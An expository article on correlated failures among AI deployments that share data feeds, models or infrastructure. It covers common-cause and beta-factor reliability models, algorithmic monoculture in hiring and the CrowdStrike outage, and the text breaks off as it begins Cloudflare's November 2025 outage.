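# Correlated Failure in AI Systems That Share Data and Decisions

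## What do AI deployments share, and when are their failures correlated?

Failures of AI systems are correlated when the systems fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. Suppose two banks each run an AI fraud screen, a program that approves or blocks card payments as they come in. Each screen could work from its own bank's records alone, but both banks subscribe to an outside company's live feed of cards, devices and merchants that have recently appeared in fraud cases. The feed improves both screens, because fraud caught at one bank helps the other block the same thief later that day. If the company then sends out an update that wrongly lists a supermarket chain, both banks start refusing their customers' cards at that chain's tills, even though neither bank has changed anything. A customer with cards from both banks can't get around the problem by switching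 cards.

Each fraud screen is a *deployment*, which is one AI system used by one organisation or in one place. A city's robotaxi fleet is another example. The company's list is a *shared feed*, which is data that one source continually sends to many systems that act on it. The banks face a trade-off that recurs wherever deployments share something. Sharing can make each deployment more accurate than it would be alone, but it also means that one fault can make them all fail.

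Engineers faced correlated failures long before AI. In a nuclear plant with two cooling pumps, one of them a spare, a single botched repair procedure can disable both. According to *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, guidance on modelling such events dates back to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, and practically every standard for safety equipment now requires engineers to account for them. Financial regulators have a related idea, systemic risk, which is the danger that a whole system breaks down rather than one of its parts. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces this idea from the bank runs of the 1930s to the crisis of 2008 and then applies it to AI models.

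### Data, decisions and infrastructure

Deployments can share data, decisions or infrastructure, and many share all of them at once.

Shared data includes live feeds, training data, and memory that several AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) read from and write to. Feeds and training data differ mostly in speed. A bad entry in a feed can reach every subscriber within minutes, as when a faulty data file spread across Cloudflare's network in November 2025 and took many websites offline. The next update can remove a bad entry just as fast. An error learned in training stays until someone retrains or replaces the model, and rival products may share it. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that the data behind different models overlaps heavily and that developers may train new models on the output of existing ones.

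Deployments share decisions when they send their cases to the same model or remote service, or follow the same policy. The banks could keep their records strictly apart and still use one supplier's model to check every payment. This kind of concentration arises partly because few companies can afford to create a leading foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that other firms adapt to many uses. Hammond and colleagues think it likely that many agents will run on a small number of similar models, though they note that some newcomers have produced strong models more cheaply.

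In a *monoculture*, many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. Hacker and colleagues distinguish two levels of risk: the failure of one widely used model, and the synchronised failure of several similar models. The distinction matters in practice because a bank can escape one supplier's faults by switching suppliers, but switching helps little if the models behave alike.

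AI deployments can share infrastructure, such as cloud computing, networks, login services and electric power. Even entirely different models that disagree about every payment will stop at the same time if they run in one data centre that loses its cooling. *Common Cause Failures* (2005), a lecture on the reliability of data centres, lists bad fuel, a faulty maintenance procedure, a manufacturing flaw and a labour strike among the possible causes of such failures.

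Rausand and Lundteigen split each such event into a root cause and a coupling factor, the property that exposes several items to the same cause. For the two banks, the wrong entry about the supermarket is the root cause and the subscription is the coupling factor. Some coupling factors on their list are easy to overlook, such as shared installation staff or written procedures. Two hospitals with different models, data and clouds still share a coupling factor if one contractor set the alarm thresholds in both.

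### Independent failures, common causes and cascades

If two deployments fail independently, the chance that both fail at once is the product of their separate chances of failing. Two fraud screens that each fail on 1% of days would fail on the same day once in 10,000 days on average, or about once in 27 years. If joint failures are more frequent than that, the failures are correlated, usually because of a common cause or a cascade.

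A *common cause* is a single fault or event that makes several systems fail directly, without one passing the failure to the next. The supermarket entry is an example. In a *cascade*, one system's failure causes another's. For example, the screen at one bank crashes, its customers switch to their other card, and the extra payments overwhelm the screen at the other bank. Rausand and Lundteigen remark that engineers still have no generally accepted definition of a common-cause failure after almost five decades of analysis. The definition they consider perhaps the most comprehensive, which Smith and Watson proposed in 1980, explicitly excludes cascades. This distinction is sensible because the remedies differ. Stopping the overflow of payments from one bank to the other would have prevented the cascade but not the supermarket failure, since both banks received the bad entry straight from its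 source.

Cascades also have a threshold. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a very large fleet of randomly connected AI agents, in which each compromised agent compromises an average of *b* further agents. If *b* is below 1, the cascade stops after a limited number of agents, however large the fleet. If *b* is above 1, it can spread to a fixed share *S* of the fleet, where *S* solves *S* = 1 − e^(−*bS*). At *b* = 1.5, that share is about 58%.

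A cascade can spread errors without any system crashing. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested whether the model could still answer ten factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. No step would have set off an alarm, because every rewrite was a readable article. Current models may well lose less information.

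An outage is easy to notice because payments stop and customers call, so engineers start looking for the fault. A wrong judgement that every deployment makes at once can last much longer, because the systems keep running at their normal speed. Suppose the feed had wrongly cleared a batch of stolen cards instead of blocking a supermarket. Nobody complains about a payment that goes through, so the banks would learn of the error when cardholders read their statements. An analyst who doubted a result might check how the other bank's system had classified the same card, but would find the same result there. Hacker and colleagues give the example of a leading language model with systematically biased outputs, whose errors would spread through hiring, lending and content moderation. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can ordinarily try another, but a second employer that uses the same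 model is likely to repeat the mistake.

### What averaging cannot remove

*Error correlation*, written ρ, is 0 when two systems' errors are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. It determines how much anyone gains by consulting many systems instead of one.

Take *n* hospitals that each use an AI system to forecast next week's influenza admissions, and suppose a regional planner averages the forecasts. Let each forecast's error have variance σ² (the average squared size of the error, if the forecasts are right on average), and let every pair of errors have correlation ρ. To get the variance of the average, add *n* variances of size σ² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of size ρσ², then divide by *n*²:

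[*n*σ² + *n*(*n* − 1)ρσ²] / *n*² = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*]

The term (1 − ρ)/*n* comes from mistakes peculiar to each hospital. Some forecasts run high and others run low, so these mistakes cancel more fully as the number of hospitals grows. The term ρ comes from error that all the forecasts share, such as the error caused by an influenza feed that undercounts cases. It doesn't depend on *n*, because averaging forecasts doesn't reduce an error they all contain. At ρ = 0.1, averaging a hundred forecasts leaves 10.9% of the variance of a single forecast, and averaging a million still leaves 10%.

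We can also ask how many independent systems would do equally well. The average of *m* independent forecasts has variance σ²/*m*. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent systems, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

| Systems | Effective number at ρ = 0.01 | at ρ = 0.1 | at ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
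| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |

So a hundred systems count as about nine at ρ = 0.1 and as about two at ρ = 0.5. The effective number approaches 1/ρ as *n* grows but never exceeds it, so going from a hundred systems to a thousand adds almost nothing in the columns for 0.1 and 0.5. The formula comes from survey statistics, where people in the same household or village tend to give similar answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to a panel of nine AI models and found that they counted as about two independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten counted as about 3.5.

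The formula treats every pair of systems as equally correlated and summarises only a variance. Hossain and colleagues caution that their figure of 3.5 does not predict how often a majority vote is right, and does not mean that three or four models could replace the ten. They also found that when errors were concentrated in a small subgroup of models, the measured average correlation could fall while the majority's decisions became less reliable.

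### When everything fails on the same day

Someone who needs at least one system to be working cares less about the average failure rate than about the chance that all the systems fail at once. K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model for such failures in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen describe it as perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model takes each unit's failure rate λ as given and splits it in two: λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ. A share β of each unit's failures comes from a common cause that strikes every unit at once, and the rest are independent.

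If ten AI systems each fail on 1% of days and their failures are independent, all ten fail on the same day with probability 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰, or about once in twenty million times the age of the universe. If β is instead 0.1, a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause common to all ten. That cause occurs on any given day with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, so all ten systems fail together on about one day in 1,000, or once in a little under three years.

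Each system still fails on about 1% of days, so the ten of them still produce 36 or 37 failures a year. The number of days with any failure falls slightly, from roughly 35 a year to 32, because some of the failures now coincide. A bank that studied only the record of its own fraud screen would notice no difference.

The result holds even when β is small. *Common Cause Failures*, the data-centre lecture, uses the same example of ten units, each with a 1% chance of failure, but sets β at only 0.01, and the chance that all ten fail is still about one in 10,000. (That version adds the common failures to the 1% instead of counting them within it, so the average rises very slightly.) For real equipment, the checklist in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives a β of between 1% and 10% for sensors. Engineers answer 37 questions on topics such as physical separation, diversity of design and staff training,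 then add up the scores. Rausand and Lundteigen report that critics find this method a bit arbitrary. None of this applies directly to AI. For fraud screens on one feed, β is the share of their failures that comes through the feed, which could be far more than a tenth.

Adding spare units does little to prevent failures from a shared cause. Rausand and Lundteigen compare a pair of safety channels, either of which suffices, with a set of three of which two must work. Independent faults are three times as likely to have disabled the set of three when it is needed. The common cause adds the same probability of failure to both designs, βλτ/2, where β is the fraction of a channel's failures that have a common cause, λ is the channel's failure rate, and τ is the time between tests. With β = 0.1 and λτ = 0.01, the common cause contributes 0.0005, while independent faults in the pair contribute only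 0.000027.

Nagaraj and Lee prove something similar for fleets of unlimited size. In their model, the harm from each agent is a private random amount plus a rare shock that hits all agents together, and they measure the average harm over the worst few per cent of cases. The private harms average out as the fleet grows, but the shock stays at full size. The figures from the ten systems can be used in their formula, with a shock that disables everything on one day in 1,000 and a private failure rate of 0.9%. An average of about 11% of the fleet is then down on the worst 1% of days, however large the fleet grows. If failures were independent at the same overall rate, the figure would be 1%. Their monograph is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative. They call calibration to real deployments the central open problem.

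The beta-factor model assumes that a common cause makes every unit fail, which can overstate the danger. If the ten systems are split into two *compartments* of five, groups that share nothing with each other, a fault in one compartment stays there. Let 22.5% of failures be common within each compartment. For rare failures β and ρ are nearly equal, so the correlation averaged over all 45 pairs of systems is still about 0.1, and the effective number is still about five. But all ten now fail together about once in 540 years instead of once in three, while all five systems in one compartment or the other fail together about every seven months.

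All of these calculations assume that each system's failure rate is 1%, whatever it shares. For AI that is the least realistic assumption, because banks subscribe to a fraud feed to lower the rate. If the feed halved each bank's failures, and a tenth of the remaining failures were common to all ten banks, all ten screens would fail together about once in five and a half years. Independent screens would practically never all fail together.

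## When does sharing improve decisions, and when does it cost more than it gains?

Sharing improves decisions because it gives each system evidence that it couldn't have collected alone. Suppose a hundred hospitals of equal size each use an AI system to forecast how many courses of an antiviral drug they will need next week. They will all need the same number, but each system sees only its own hospital's patients, and its forecast has a typical error (standard deviation) of 20 courses. If the hospitals pool their observations and the errors are independent, averaging across *n* hospitals reduces the error variance of each decision from σ² to σ²/*n*. With a hundred hospitals, the typical error falls from 20 courses to 2.

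However, every hospital now makes the same error. When the hospitals forecast separately, some ordered too much and others too little, so their errors partly cancelled out and the typical error in the region's total order was 20 × √100 = 200 courses. With the pooled forecast, they all order too much or all order too little, typically by 2 courses each, so the typical total error is still 2 × 100 = 200 courses. Pooling therefore makes each hospital's order far more accurate but doesn't change the region's typical total error. Sharing does more harm than good only if something else goes wrong, and the most obvious possibility is a fault in the shared service itself.

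### Connected, separate and grouped systems

Take a hundred AI systems with a hundred different operators. Each system on its own fails with probability 2% a year, independently of the rest. If the operators connect them all to one shared service, the rate falls to 0.5%, because each system benefits from what the others have seen. The failures that remain all come from the shared service, so when one system fails, all hundred fail. (The figures are invented.)

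Connecting the systems cuts the expected number of failures a year from 2 (100 × 0.02) to 0.5 (100 × 0.005). If each failure does the same harm regardless of how many others happen at the same time, this removes three quarters of the expected harm.

But harm often grows faster than the number of failures. A hospital whose system is down can send patients to its neighbours, unless their systems are down too. *Contagion and Stability in Financial Networks* (2016) builds on work by Beale and colleagues that similarly assigns an economic cost to banks failing at the same time. For illustration, we assume that harm grows with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, so one failure does 1 unit of harm, ten do 100 and a hundred do 10,000. At first, we also treat all the failures in a year as simultaneous, as if nobody could repair a system before the year ended.

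The number of failures among the separate systems has mean 2 and variance 100 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 1.96. The expected harm is the expected square of that number, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean, or 1.96 + 4, about 6. The expected harm from the connected systems is 0.005 × 100² = 50, more than eight times as much, even though each one fails only a quarter as often.

The operators could instead form ten separate groups of ten, each with its own copy of the service. If each group fails with probability *q*, the expected harm is 100 × [10*q*(1 − *q*) + (10*q*)²]. If the failure rate still falls to 0.5%, the expected harm is about 5.2, slightly less than if the systems stayed separate. If the rate falls only to 1% because each group gathers less evidence, the expected harm is about 10.9, clearly more than if they stayed separate.

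| Arrangement | Failure rate of each system | Expected failures a year | Expected harm if a year's failures all coincide | Expected harm if repairs take a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 2% | 2 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| All connected | 0.5% | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Ten groups of ten | 0.5% | 0.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Ten groups of ten | 1% | 1 | 10.9 | 10.0 |

The groups beat separate systems only if their failure rate is below about 0.57%, so a group of ten has to achieve about 95% of the improvement that a network of a hundred would. Even this threshold rests on an assumption about repairs that favors the groups. If operators repair a system within a day, separate failures hardly ever coincide and their expected harm drops to about 2, as the last column shows. The members of a group still fail at the same moment, so quick repair barely helps them. With squared harm, a group of ten is then worth forming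 only if it cuts each member's failure rate to less than a tenth, from 2% to under 0.2%. A pair would have to cut it to less than half.

Whether sharing is worthwhile depends on how steeply harm grows with the number of failures and how much of the gain remains when systems share only in small groups. Using the yearly count, connecting all hundred systems does about as much harm as keeping them separate, roughly 3 units, if harm grows as the number of failures to the power 1.4. Connection is better only if harm grows more slowly than this. An individual operator has little reason to calculate this, since joining the network cuts its own failure rate from 2% to 0.5% regardless of what happens to the others.

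The 0.5% may not stay fixed as the network grows, either. Nagaraj and Lee model a bad software update as an accident that affects the whole AI fleet, but they also consider a deliberate attacker. If the attacker's gain grows in proportion to the fleet while the cost of the attack stays the same, the risk to the whole fleet rises with its size.

### Small shocks and large ones

Economists have studied the same choice between one network and many groups in banking. In *Risk-sharing and contagion in networks* (Cabrales, Gottardi and Vega-Redondo, 2014), a shock hits one firm at random, and the firms connected to it bear part of the loss. A firm defaults if its share of the loss exceeds its assets net of its debts.

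In a simplified version, each firm can absorb a loss of 1, and a group splits any loss equally. A loss of 8 ruins a firm on its own, but a group of ten survives it because each member loses only 0.8. A loss of 50 ruins all ten members of such a group, but a group of a hundred survives it because each member loses only 0.5. A loss of 150 ruins all hundred firms, whereas it would have ruined only one if they had not shared losses.

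Cabrales and colleagues studied how to group firms so that the fewest are expected to default. If large shocks are rare enough, a single connected group is best. If the distribution of shocks has a fat tail, meaning that very large shocks are fairly likely, the groups should be as small as possible. For some mixtures of these two kinds of distribution, medium-sized groups are best. Firms that face different kinds of shock should be in different groups. In the simulations in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, drawing a small fraction of shocks from a fat-tailed distribution could change the best structure from well connected to isolated.

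This result only partly applies to AI. A financial loss gets smaller for each firm as more firms share it, whereas a wrong entry in a data feed reaches every subscriber in full. The argument for one large network therefore applies to resources that AI deployments can divide, such as spare computing capacity or a pool of staff who can take over by hand. Adding subscribers to a shared feed or model may make faults rarer, but it doesn't make them smaller.

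### When everyone relies on the same signal

Sharing can also do harm when the shared service works as intended. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, modelled agents who want their decisions to be right but also close to each other's. A share trader, for example, wants to know what a company is worth, but also what other people will think, because she will have to sell the share to them. An AI trading program would have the same incentives.

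In the model, each of a very large number of agents chooses a number. An agent loses more the further its number is from the true value θ and from the numbers the others choose. The parameter *r*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on matching the others, and 1 − *r* is the weight on accuracy. Agents' gains and losses from matching cancel out across the group, so the group as a whole benefits only from accuracy.

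Each agent receives a public signal *y*, which is the same for everyone, and a private signal *x*. Their errors are independent, and their precisions (1 divided by the error variance) are α for the public signal and β for the private one. An agent that cared only about the truth would choose (α*y* + β*x*)/(α + β). In equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing its choice, each chooses

[α*y* + (1 − *r*)β*x*] / [α + (1 − *r*)β]

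The factor 1 − *r* reduces the weight of the private signal, so the agents rely on the public signal more than its precision warrants. This is rational because each agent cares about what the others will do as well as about θ. Suppose the two signals are equally precise. An agent's best estimate of θ gives its private signal a weight of one half. Its best estimate of what the others believe on average gives that signal only a quarter, because it can't see their private signals but knows they have all seen the public signal *y*. Its estimate of what the others think the others believe gives it an eighth. The more an agent cares about what others will do, the more these later estimates matter, and each is closer to the public signal than the one before.

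The expected squared error of each agent's choice is

[α + (1 − *r*)²β] / [α + (1 − *r*)β]²

Differentiating with respect to α shows that a slightly more precise public signal makes this error larger if and only if

α/β < (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)

The right-hand side is positive only if *r* is above one half, so the condition can hold only if the agents care more about matching one another than about the truth. More precise private signals always help. The table shows the case *r* = 3/4 and β = 1.

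| Precision of the public signal (α/β) | Most accurate weight on it | Weight in equilibrium | Squared error with the most accurate weights | Squared error in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.50 | 0.68 |

A public signal one-eighth as precise as a private one gets three times the weight its precision justifies, and the squared error is a third larger than it would be without the public signal.

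Commentators took this as an argument that central banks should say less. In a 2006 reply subtitled *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con*, Svensson pointed out that the condition is narrow. The expression (2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*) is at most 1/8, at *r* = 3/4, so making the public signal more precise can do harm only while its error variance is more than eight times that of a private signal. At *r* = 5/8 or 7/8, the threshold is ten and two-thirds times. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any private agent. A public signal as precise as a private one is also always better than none, because the break-even precision, β(2*r* − 1), is less than β.

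Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in *Social Value of Public Information* (2006), but added that the break-even precision can still be high when *r* is close to 1. At *r* = 0.95, the public signal needs 90% of the precision of a private one. They also dropped the assumption that public and private errors are independent. In their example, two agents with *r* = 1/2 have private signals with an error variance of 1/2, half of which comes from a shared misconception. The central bank can publish a poor estimate, which has an error variance of 1 but is free of the misconception, or a better one. In one version of the example, the better estimate has an error variance of 1/2, half of it from the same misconception. The formulas give a squared error of about 0.35 with the poor estimate and about 0.39 with the better one. Svensson replied that a more sensible benchmark is a bank that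 can average the agents' private signals, and that publishing its best estimate then helps. By contrast, James and Lawler found in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (2007) that the original warning is considerably stronger if the central bank also acts on the economy directly.

Svensson's reply seems decisive for many AI deployments. A bank gains nothing by blocking the same cards as its rivals, so *r* is close to zero for a fraud screen, and a feed that draws on many banks should be more precise than any one bank's records. The original result applies more plausibly to trading programs that react to sparse rumours. The shared-misconception example is harder to dismiss, because a bank's own model may well have learned from some of the same data as the feed.

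Sharing can also do harm even when the signal isn't poor and no one wants to match the others. The results above all judge the group by the accuracy of its individual members. Morris and Shin also consider a planner who cares about the average of everyone's choices, and for that planner the danger is much greater. Suppose the hundred hospitals don't pool their observations, but each combines its own forecast with the same outside forecast, which is just as accurate. Each sensibly gives the two equal weight, and its typical error falls from 20 courses to about 14. But the typical error in the region's total order rises from 200 courses to about 1,000, because the outside forecast's error doesn't cancel across the region as the hospitals' own errors largely do.

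A planner who had to supply the whole region would want the hospitals to give the outside forecast a weight of about 1%. If they keep weighting it by its precision, it reduces the error in the regional total only when it is more than 98 times as precise as a single hospital's forecast, which is nearly the precision of all hundred hospitals' forecasts pooled. Whether the outside forecast helps therefore depends on whether the damage comes from shortages at individual hospitals or from the shortage across the region.

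### One ranking for every employer

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) found that a shared tool can lower the quality of decisions even if it never breaks down, it is more accurate than the alternatives, and its users have no wish to make matching decisions. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. They choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can use its own human evaluator, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

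The effect appears with just three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. In the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, a ranking's probability is proportional to φ^(−*d*), where *d* is the number of pairs in the wrong order and a larger φ means greater accuracy. With φ = 2 for the human evaluators and 2.15 for the algorithm, an evaluator puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm 59.5% of the time. The expected value of a firm's hire is then as follows.

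| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.230 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.272 | 1.233 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and each gets 1.233. Each would have got 1.241 if both had kept their evaluators. They do worse with the algorithm because if a shared ranking places the best candidate last, neither firm hires her, whereas two independent rankings would both have to undervalue her. The best candidate goes unhired 12.9% of the time with the shared algorithm and 11.6% of the time with separate evaluators.

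The general theorem rests on two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the candidate whom either ranking puts first is, on average, better than the one it puts second. Once one firm has hired the top candidate from a ranking, the other firm therefore does better with a new, independent ranking than with second place on the old one. The second is that the firm that hires second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, which is more likely to leave good candidates behind. When both conditions hold, then for evaluators of any given accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm is better off using, whatever its rival does, even though both would hire better people if neither used it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can make everyone's journey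 slower.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the evaluators. The first condition implies that a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator. As the algorithm's accuracy increases, the firm eventually becomes indifferent. At that point, sharing the algorithm is worth as much to the firm as using an evaluator against a rival that uses the algorithm. The second condition implies that using an evaluator is worth more when the rival also uses one, so both firms would do better with evaluators. If the algorithm then becomes very slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers to use it, even though both would still do better with evaluators.

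The harm disappears once the algorithm is accurate enough. In the example with three candidates, both firms adopt the algorithm and end up worse off only if it ranks the best candidate first between 59.3% and 60.5% of the time (φ between about 2.14 and 2.22). Above that range, the firms make better hires by sharing the algorithm than by using separate evaluators. Below it, they don't both choose the algorithm.

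The kind of error in the rankings also matters. The Mallows model always satisfies the two conditions. For rankings based on scores with random noise, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that both conditions hold with three candidates and either Gaussian or Laplacian noise. With fifteen candidates and Laplacian noise, they found a case in which the first condition fails and a firm does better using the same ranking as its rival than using an equally accurate independent one. In another standard model, Plackett-Luce, sharing makes no difference. That model builds a ranking by drawing one candidate at a time from those who remain, so once the top candidate is taken, the next one on the same ranking is statistically equivalent to the top remaining candidate on a new ranking.

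When the harm occurs, it can be small. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one case with two firms. In a case with three firms, each firm's expected value was about 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. They note that the percentage loss has no general limit if some candidates cost a firm more than they produce, because the total value can then change from positive to negative.

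In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that if no candidate has a negative value, firms choosing freely among shared and private rankings get at least half the total value that the best arrangement would give them, however many firms there are. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 theorem.) The proof assumes that a ranking is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, wherever it places the rest. The loss can still approach half, as in a case they constructed where only two candidates in a huge pool are worth anything and every firm uses a ranking that reliably identifies the better one but does nothing to identify the other.

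The guarantee weakens if the rankings are biased. If a ranking can be up to twice as likely to order a pair wrongly as correctly, the best arrangement could be worth up to five times what the firms achieve. With no restriction on the rankings, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of firms.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the case against shared rankings is weaker than it looks. They object that the 2021 theorem, which Raghavan helped prove, assumes that separate evaluators make independent errors, but real evaluators don't. Human recruiters tend to overrate attractive candidates, for example, and different algorithms learn from overlapping data. The more the separate rankings share errors, the less is lost by replacing them with one.

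Hedden and Raghavan's other main argument is that a shared ranking can contain all the information in the separate ones. They simulated a market with 1,000 candidates and compared three systems: independent estimates for each firm, one ordinary shared estimate, and one shared estimate that averaged all the independent ones. The shared average produced the best hires. The independent estimates did almost as well, and the ordinary shared estimate did worst. Hospitals get the same gain from pooling, but somebody has to collect and combine every firm's evidence, which Hedden and Raghavan concede may cost too much in practice. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that the shared average breaks down, and the calculation for a hundred connected systems applies to that case.

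Hedden and Raghavan think the most compelling objection to a shared ranking may be that it can stop everyone from learning, though critics have hardly raised it. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform happen to scroll past a good candidate, the platform may rank her so low that later recruiters never see her. Nobody then gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. Recruiters who search separately, at career fairs or conferences, are less efficient, but one of them may meet her and find out how good she is.

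## What happened when one data file was sent to every machine?

Security companies share data because information about an attack on one customer helps protect the others. That information soon goes out of date as attackers change their methods, so CrowdStrike and Cloudflare built feeds that send each update to every machine at once. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's feed delivered a file that the receiving software couldn't handle, and the machines failed together. The same thing happened at Cloudflare on 18 November 2025.

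In both outages, ordinary code failed while handling a data file. Both companies use machine learning to detect attacks, but neither outage happened because a model misclassified an attacker or a customer. Code could fail the same way in any AI system that takes live data from a central source.

### From threat data to a crash

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security product for laptops, desktops and servers. Falcon's sensor, a program on each machine, records what other programs are doing and reports to CrowdStrike, whose engineers use the reports to write new detection rules. Reports from one customer's machines can therefore help protect other customers. CrowdStrike senior vice president Adam Meyers compares this protection to "community immunity" in *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's transcript of a September 2024 hearing.

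CrowdStrike had two ways of updating its customers' machines. It released new versions of its sensor, including the sensor's AI models, first to its own computers, then to volunteers and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike sent new detection rules for the existing sensor in small configuration files, 10 to 12 times a day, to all customers in one session. Even customers that had stayed two versions behind received these files immediately.

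The file that caused the outage, Channel File 291, deals with named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to each other. Attackers also use them to control computers they have broken into. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the 19 July update targeted malicious pipes that the company had recently observed.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition of a rule type and the sensor's code. In February 2024, the company released a sensor that could apply a new type of rule to named pipes. The definition of this type listed 21 fields, each holding a pattern to compare with a fact about the pipe, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 facts. This did no harm at first because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to look up the missing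 value.

One of the two rules added on 19 July had a specific pattern in that field. The next time Windows reported activity on a pipe, the sensor looked for the 21st item in a list of 20 memory addresses. It took whatever value came after the twentieth and treated it as another address. It checked only that this value wasn't zero, then tried to read from a location that didn't exist.

This part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the mistake crashed the whole computer. In an ordinary application, it would have crashed only that application. Meyers defended running the sensor in the kernel, saying that this lets it see everything that happens on a machine and makes it harder for attackers to disable. Representative Eric Swalwell suggested that Apple's restrictions on kernel access might have prevented a similar failure on its computers. Meyers replied that each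 operating system has its pros and cons.

### Why the tests missed it

CrowdStrike had tested the new type of rule with 12 automated test cases and then, on 5 March, with a stress test on a variety of systems. It had also released four rules of this type to customers in March and April without trouble. The 21st field had held a wildcard in all of these tests and releases, so they could not show what would happen with any other value, and neither could further releases of the same kind.

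A program called the Content Validator checked each file before release. It compared the new rules with the written definition, found that they correctly used 21 fields, and approved them. The mistake was in the definition, which didn't match the sensor, so the validator couldn't find it by relying on the definition. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says the company released the file because it trusted the validator, the stress test in March and the earlier successful releases. Loading the file on one computer with a current sensor would very probably have exposed the fault, but CrowdStrike didn't require this test for each new rule.

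Meyers told the committee that the validator had been in use for over a decade and that, to his knowledge, this problem had never occurred before. Ten updates a day for a decade is about 36,500 files. One serious failure in 36,500 would be an excellent rate if each file went to a single customer. But CrowdStrike sent every file to every customer, so one failure was enough to cause what committee members called the largest IT outage in history.

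### Seventy-eight minutes, then days of repair

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and replaced it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. The file could crash only Windows machines that had a sensor released since February and were online during those 78 minutes. Macs and Linux machines didn't use the file.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Microsoft pointed out that the damage was greater than this percentage suggests, because many of CrowdStrike's customers run critical services. Hospitals cancelled operations, airlines grounded flights and some emergency call centres stopped working. Swalwell cited an estimate by the insurer Parametrix that the outage affected a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, and caused $5.4 billion in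 losses.

Replacing the file did not fix many of the machines that had already crashed. Falcon starts early when a computer boots, to catch malicious software that also starts early. According to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* (2024), the crashed machines kept restarting, loading the faulty file and crashing again. To recover, a machine had to download the corrected file before the next crash. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recommended plugging in a network cable before restarting, because a wired connection starts considerably faster than Wi-Fi.

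If that failed, someone had to delete the file by hand, and on an encrypted machine they might first need to find a recovery key. One way to fix a cloud server was to detach its disk, connect it to a working server, delete the file and put the disk back. CrowdStrike later produced a USB stick that deleted the file automatically, and on 22 July it introduced a method that didn't require anyone to be at the machine. A committee member from Mississippi said that workers in rural areas might have waited days for the right technician.

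By the evening of 24 July, the number of Falcon's Windows sensors online was back to more than 97% of its level the week before, and by 29 July it was back to about 99% of that level. A difference of 1% from week to week is normal. These percentages include sensors on machines that never crashed, so the proportion of crashed machines back in service was probably lower.

### How a permission change stopped Cloudflare

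Cloudflare runs a network that sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. The company estimates that about 20% of websites use it (Krebs on Security, 2025). Its Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to score every request by whether it seems to come from a person or an automated program. Website owners use the scores to decide which bots to let in.

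*Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) is the company's own account of the failure, written by its chief executive, Matthew Prince. The model scores each request using a set of its traits, called features, which are listed in a configuration file. Every five minutes, a database query rebuilt this file and Cloudflare sent it across its whole network. Prince says the file must go out often and quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly.

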